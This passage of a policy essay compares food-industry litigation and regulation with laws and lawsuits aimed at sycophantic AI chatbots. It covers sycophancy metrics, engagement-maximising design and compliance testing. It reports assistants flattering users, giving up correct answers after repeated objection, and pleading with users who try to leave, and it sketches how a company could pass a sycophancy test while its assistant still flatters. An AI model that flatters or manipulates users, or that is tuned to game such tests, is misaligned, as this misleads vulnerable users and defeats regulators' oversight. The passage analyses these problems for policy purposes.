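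In August 2025, Judge Mia Roberts Perez dismissed the complaint in *Martinez v. Kraft Heinz Company, Inc*. She was "deeply concerned" about how companies made and marketed these foods, but only nine of the complaint's 668 paragraphs were specifically about Martinez. He had listed more than 100 brands but had not named any product he had eaten. One of those brands, Old El Paso, sells at least 111 products.

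Martinez then proposed a 437-page complaint naming 179 products that he had eaten between 2009 and 2021, most of them several times a month. Perez (2026) rejected that version too, in a second *Martinez v. Kraft Heinz Company, Inc* opinion on June 30, 2026. Martinez has appealed.

Other plaintiffs are trying narrower claims. Seven more personal injury suits were pending in July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Attempt to Amend in the First UPF Personal Injury Suit Fails* (2026). The plaintiff in the Florida case has since reduced the complaint to one disease and about 80 products.

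### Why it is hard to blame one product

An injured person has to prove that a product can cause the illness (general causation) and that it caused theirs (specific causation). Perez accepted that Martinez might have plausibly alleged general causation, but his claim failed on specific causation because it did not meet the but-for test, which is whether he would have stayed healthy without a particular product or company.

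An example with invented numbers shows why a varied diet makes this difficult. Suppose each of 179 products adds one unit of harm, and a person becomes ill above 150 units. Removing any one product leaves 178 units. If 11 companies made about 16 products each, removing one company's products leaves about 163. The person would still be ill in either case, so no single product or company passes the test, even though the products together caused the illness.

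Courts sometimes relax the rule, but Perez found that the exceptions didn't apply. In a 1948 California case, two men fired their guns carelessly and a pellet hit someone in the eye. The victim couldn't tell whose gun it came from, so the court required each man to prove that he hadn't fired it. Courts have also divided liability by market share when several manufacturers sold an identical drug and the patient couldn't tell whose pills had caused the harm. Martinez, however, knew who had made his food, and a cheese slice and a soda have different ingredients and may not be equally harmful.

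Agneshwar and Wiesner (2026) argue in *UPF Litigation Update* that studies of whole populations don't solve the problem either. They are defense lawyers, but the point is sound. Suppose a disease affects 100 in every 10,000 people who eat little ultra-processed food and 150 in every 10,000 who eat a lot. Even if the food causes the entire difference, 100 of those 150 patients would have become ill anyway, so the chance that it caused any one patient's illness is about one in three. Civil courts usually require more than one in two. A city, however, bears costs from all 50 extra cases, whichever patients they are.

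### San Francisco's lawsuit

On December 2, 2025, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued ten food companies on behalf of the people of California. The suit alleges that they engineered foods to encourage cravings, targeted children and knew the products were making people ill (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). The city points to a 1999 meeting in Minneapolis where a Kraft vice president warned the heads of the largest food companies that the damage to public health rivaled that of tobacco. It wants the court to stop deceptive marketing, order the companies to reduce the harm, and impose restitution and penalties.

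Neither of the suit's two claims requires proof that a particular person became ill. *A Second Bite at the (Candied) Apple* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) explains that under California's Unfair Competition Law, the city needs to show that the marketing would deceive a reasonable consumer, not that it made anyone ill. Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so 100,000 sales could cost a company $250 million if a court counted each one as a violation.

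The other claim is public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. A court can order companies to help repair such harm without linking it to one person's injury, as in earlier lead paint cases, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond*.

The city still faces serious difficulties. Agneshwar and Wiesner argue that it must prove general causation and may need a way to divide the costs among companies. The trade group objects that scientists have no agreed definition of "ultra-processed", and by mid-June 2026 the federal government had not finished writing one. For the deception claim, the city must identify marketing that misled people, not just show that the food was unhealthy.

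So far, the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Foley Mansfield's *Litigation Targeting Ultra-Processed Foods* reports that the companies moved it to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in April 2026 because California, not San Francisco, was the real plaintiff. In July there was still no timetable for arguments over whether the claims were legally sound. *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in August the city lost its bid to recover $83,000 it had spent on the dispute.

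### How long each tool took

Chile began enforcing its law four years after passing it, but the law changed recipes quickly. *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages* found that the share of products above the first, looser limits had fallen from 51% to 44% by early 2017, about eight months after enforcement began. Firms kept changing recipes as the limits tightened.

| Tool | Timing | Change so far |
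|---|---|---|
| Chile's labels, marketing limits and school ban | Passed in 2012, enforced from 2016 | New recipes within a year, and lower purchases of sugar and calories |
| British advertising limits | Proposed in 2018, in force from 2026 | New advertising tactics, with no measured effect on diets yet |
| Philadelphia lawsuit | Filed in 2024, rejected in 2025 and 2026 | No changes ordered, with an appeal pending |
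| San Francisco lawsuit | Filed in December 2025 | No decision on its main claims by August 2026 |

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal records even before a verdict. Researchers studied Lunchables and other foods using tobacco company papers that became public largely through lawsuits over cigarettes. Martinez's case ended before companies had to hand over records, but San Francisco's could still reach that stage.

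## Rules and lawsuits aimed at flattering assistants, tested against the food record

Chile's food law set its limits in grams, so a cereal maker could work out in advance whether a recipe would need a black label. New York's newest chatbot law, effective January 1, 2027, bans "flattery or sycophancy" toward minors but defines neither word. Without an agreed way to measure flattery, governments can't simply copy the sugar levy or the Chilean labels. Rules against specific behaviors, such as pleading with a user who says goodbye, and lawsuits over false safety claims are more likely to work.

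### What the law requires of chatbots

The first American chatbot laws deal mainly with disclosure and self-harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. Companies must also remind minors every three hours to take a break. An early version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", but the final law has no such clause.

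Two laws signed in 2026 cover flattery, but only toward minors. California's governor signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, on September 10 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The bill is known as Adam's Law, after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. New York's governor signed the other law on October 28 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

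| Law | Main duties begin | Who it protects | Flattery | Engagement design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | February 2025 | Everyone | Only within manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Same condition |
| New York's first companion law | November 2025 | Everyone | Not covered | Not covered, apart from reminders that the chatbot isn't human |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Not covered | Break reminders for minors |
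| New York S. 9051-B | January 2027 | Minors | Banned | Bans emotional appeals, and engagement that overrides safety guardrails |
| California SB 1119 | July 2027 | Minors | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery | Time limits, no push notifications by default, no discouraging breaks |

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that restricts how a chatbot may manipulate adults in general. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior and cause them significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. Most flattery probably doesn't meet that standard. Even the most effective plea in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues kept people for little more than an extra minute, and it is hard to call that significant harm. A flattering answer that cost someone their savings might qualify, but a regulator would still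 have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative. That could be difficult, because companies may have trained their assistants to flatter by accident.

The two 2026 laws probably cover general assistants, which many people use for companionship, as well as companion apps. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, except tools limited to a narrow purpose such as customer service.

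These laws may affect adults too. In New York, a company must check a user's age before offering the banned features, so an adult who refuses the check could get the less flattering version. California lets a company skip age checks if it gives everyone the protections meant for children. Few companies are likely to choose that, because it would limit every user to two hours a day by default.

### How California narrowed its rule on flattery

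The final wording of California's SB 1119 leaves out the link between flattery and engagement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes an earlier draft that defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". That draft barred responses sycophantic enough to impair a user's ability to decide freely. The final text, as reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026), covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

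The draft targeted exactly what critics complain about, but a prosecutor would often have needed the company's A/B tests to prove a violation. The final version is easier to apply to a transcript, but it covers less. "You obviously have good instincts" is praise, so a court could decide whether it was excessive. The clause doesn't cover an assistant that abandons a correct answer when a teenager objects but offers no praise. New York's term "sycophancy" might cover that behavior, and the state's attorney general can write rules to clarify the term.

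New York's clause on engagement bans outputs that optimize engagement in ways that "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails, so it does little to restrict a company whose chatbot has few guardrails.

New York can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. California's penalty for a negligent violation is up to $5,000 per affected child, so a violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million.

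### The lawsuits against OpenAI and others

Florida's June 2026 suit called sycophancy a "design feature" of ChatGPT. It probably gave other plaintiffs a model to follow, as *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) suggested. On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas followed on October 23.

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promised a safe product and sold a harmful one. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to bring. By their account, the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion to support their allegation that OpenAI was "working to manipulate users, juice engagement, and build dependency". OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children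 into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). All the incidents may predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August.

Because these are mainly claims about deception, a state could win without a court deciding how much flattery is too much. San Francisco has the same advantage in its suit against food companies. But if OpenAI lost, it could make more modest promises without changing ChatGPT's behavior, unless the court or a settlement required more.

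People who sue over their own injuries after months with a chatbot have an easier start than Bryce Martinez did in Philadelphia, because they usually know which chatbot they used and may have every message. They must still prove that they would not have been harmed without it, and a transcript can't prove that.

Meta's August 2026 settlement, which ended a trial over teenage social media addiction, is the best evidence that states can change a digital product through lawsuits. Nobody knows yet whether children are better off as a result. Social media features such as endless scrolling are also easier to identify than an assistant's flattering tone.

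Lawsuits have changed chatbots faster than they have changed ultra-processed food, though the known changes mostly protect children from serious harm and don't make assistants more candid. The companion app Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after several families sued, and AlgeriaTech reports that it and Google settled several suits over minors in January 2026. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, another companion app, €5 million in 2025, but for its handling of personal data and age checks, not for manipulating users.

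Lawsuits and investigations can also bring out internal records. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such an order does not accuse a company of wrongdoing. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former federal consumer protection officials, lists more specific questions, such as whether a company has run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behavior and whether executives' pay depends on how many messages people send. The answers would help settle whether companies knowingly made their assistants less candid to increase engagement.

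### Why sycophancy has no agreed unit

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several different behaviors. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring it:

- describing the user to the model and seeing whether its answers shift to suit that person
- asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer
- putting misleading words in a question
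- pairing an image with a false statement about it
- having another language model grade the answers

Results from these tests can't be converted into one another, and each test has a weakness. A model that adapts to a description of the user may just be personalizing its answer sensibly. One that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be generally unreliable rather than sycophantic. None of the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic.

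Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, tried to fill that gap. They had 877 people in three studies read conversations between a user and a chatbot, then rate the chatbot. The final scale has eight statements, each scored from 1 to 5, in three groups:

- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions (three statements)
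- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery (three statements)
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation (two statements)

Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on the scale than those instructed to challenge the user, including when language models did the rating. A regulator could therefore use language models to apply the scale cheaply to thousands of conversations.

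But the scale doesn't record whether the user was right. Rehani and colleagues left this out because many personal conversations have no correct answer. The omission makes the scale useful for research but risky as a legal limit, as some invented ratings show.

| Reply about investing in a cousin's restaurant | Agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement | Average of the eight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
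| Cheerful support for a plan based on healthy accounts | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Flat approval of a plan based on no accounts at all | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

A legal limit of 3 would rule out the good advice and permit the dangerous advice. A company could also meet the limit by making its assistant duller but no more willing to disagree. Rehani and colleagues found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, so a company that lowered its score this way might remove something users value and leave the harmful agreement in place.

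A regulator could avoid much of this by measuring only agreement, and only in conversations where experts had already judged the user wrong. That would work for questions about tax deadlines and drug doses, but experts might disagree about who is wrong in a quarrel between sisters.

### How a company could pass a test and still flatter

Even an accurate test can miss flattery that emerges in long conversations. Suppose the law lets an assistant abandon a correct answer no more than 5% of the time when a user objects once. An assistant that does so 3% of the time passes. If each objection has the same independent chance of success, the chance that the assistant gives in at least once to someone who objects 30 times is

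1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%

Once an assistant has given in, the user can quote its words back to it. Real assistants may resist better or worse than this, but the unmodified model Naveed and Fain tested was often wrong after repeated pushback.

A tester who opens a new account would also miss the effect of memory, since models agree more when they have a profile of the user. Standard tests can miss a chatbot that misleads only a few susceptible people, as they did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

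A serious test would therefore need long conversations, accounts with months of history, simulated users who are lonely or gullible, and prompts the company had never seen. Even then, testers could only guess at what real users do. Real conversation logs would be better evidence, but collecting them raises privacy problems.

For minors, California's law requires assistants by default to turn off memory between conversations and end a continuous session after one hour. This limits how far flattery can build up, without anyone having to measure it.

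The independent audits that California requires are less helpful. The auditor reports on whether a company has suitable policies, follows them and has tested its safeguards, but doesn't have to measure flattery separately. A company could pass with a well-documented policy and a poor test. Larger companies must have their first audit by 2029, while those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companion apps, where the evidence of manipulation is strongest.

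### The free-speech objection

A law against flattering assistants could face a free-speech objection that a limit on sugar would not, because an assistant's answer may be speech. American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and "your plan sounds great" is an opinion. An adult who wants an encouraging chatbot could argue that the government has no business deciding how encouraging it may be.

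Vague wording makes the problem worse. A technology trade group called New York's definitions "vague and subjective" and warned that they would discourage AI that is good for young people (Sepe, 2026, *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*). The group represents companies the law would restrict, but the law's text partly supports its complaint. New York bans answers framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, even when the user asks for them. If a 17-year-old asks which of two essay openings is better, a cautious company might have its chatbot avoid choosing. The law also bars using personal information from an earlier session, so a chatbot tutor couldn't take into account that the student had mentioned panicking during exams.

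It is unclear how far the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech, and the case settled before an appeals court could consider the question. Food companies have used the First Amendment to block even a factual warning. In 2019, a federal appeals court stopped San Francisco from requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks because the warnings would have taken up too much space.

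The free-speech objection is strongest against a ban on flattering adults and much weaker against laws on false advertising, which courts have long accepted. Limits on session length, notifications and memory don't depend on what a chatbot says, so they are probably easier to defend than limits on praise, though they still restrict access to speech.

### The case for a duty of care

A duty of care would not need a unit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a federal law that would require chatbot companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough because companies can quietly drop them.

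The GPT-4o update shows how such a duty might work if it also covered adults. A court could ask whether a careful company would have released the update without a sycophancy test after its own staff had warned that the model validated users too readily. The court wouldn't need to decide exactly how sycophantic the model was. The duty could also adapt as researchers develop better tests, whereas a fixed threshold could soon be out of date.

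Because of this flexibility, companies would learn what counts as reasonable only after years of cases. Some might respond by making their assistants refuse to discuss anything sensitive, which could leave a distressed teenager with no help. People who sued would still have to prove that the company's carelessness caused their injury. A damages award is also worth little if the company has no money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its technology may stay in use under license, with bidding due to start at $20 million.

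Required testing is therefore the more promising half of the proposal, because it could prevent harm before anyone had to sue. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies for similar tests, as well as procedures to recall models with dangerous sycophantic outputs. Recalling an assistant is much easier than recalling food, because no one has to remove products from shelves. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days.

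### Testing each food measure

The food policies that changed recipes most had a measurable quantity, a clear threshold, a way to check compliance, and a substitute that customers accepted. Lawsuits can work without a measurable quantity or a threshold, since a judge or a settlement can decide what a company must change.

| Food measure | Closest counterpart | Quantity and threshold | Independent tester | Substitute users accept |
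|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans fat ban | Ban on pleading with users who leave | Share of goodbyes, near zero | Can test from outside | A polite farewell |
| Sugar levy | Charge on a sycophancy score | No agreed score | Would need long chats and memory | Probably slightly more candid answers |
| Salt targets | Staged cuts on a shared test | Change from each company's starting point | Would need unseen prompts | Same |
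| Warning labels | Published scores | No agreed score | Same | Same |
| Child advertising limits | Time, notification and advertising limits for minors | Minutes and messages | Auditors can check logs | Depends on the child |
| Consumer protection suits | The same suits | Not required | Court-ordered records | Not required |

**Bans on specific behavior** transfer best from food to AI assistants. Outsiders can count manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, and a companion app can do without them. Flourish gave none in 200 tests, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5%. New York's ban on emotional appeals would cover "I need you" but might miss the most effective tactic, which is to make people curious by hinting that the chatbot has more to say. California's rule against discouraging breaks is more likely to cover that tactic. Neither rule protects adults, and neither has taken effect,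 so there is no evidence yet of how companies will respond.

Legal pressure, including consumer protection suits, can change digital products, as Meta's settlement and Character.AI's ban on minors show, but neither is evidence that it can make an assistant more candid.

Staged targets are promising but unproven. A regulator wouldn't need a universal unit of flattery if it gave every company the same hidden test each year and asked each to improve gradually from its own starting point. OpenAI's results with GPT-5 suggest that large reductions are possible. A small step toward candor would probably reduce user satisfaction only slightly, and if rivals took it together, no company would lose users by going first. Britain's food programs suggest that the regulator would have to keep checking and hold a credible threat in reserve. It would also need to replace the test regularly, since companies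 would learn to do well on it.

Time and advertising limits for minors are easy to check, but they affect how much children use a chatbot more than what it tells them. California's two-hour limit is far above teenagers' average daily use of ChatGPT, by OpenAI's figures, so it would mainly affect the heaviest users, who may need it most. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it on one app can open another. The advertising rule bars companies from targeting advertisements using personal information from a child's chats, but it lets them use an interest in products that the child mentions during the session.

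The effect of **labels** depends on what they disclose. Telling people that a chatbot isn't human is unlikely to protect them from flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, advice influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. Published sycophancy scores could do more if companies changed their assistants to avoid bad scores, as Chilean firms changed recipes to avoid a black label. The scores would need the same trustworthy test as staged targets.

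Of the food policies, a levy transfers worst to AI assistants. The British soft drinks levy gave firms a reason to get below 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. A levy based on a disputed sycophancy score would give companies a reason to improve the score, perhaps by making a cheerful assistant flat. Taxing minutes of use would be easier, but it would tax a patient tutor as heavily as a chatbot designed to keep people from leaving.
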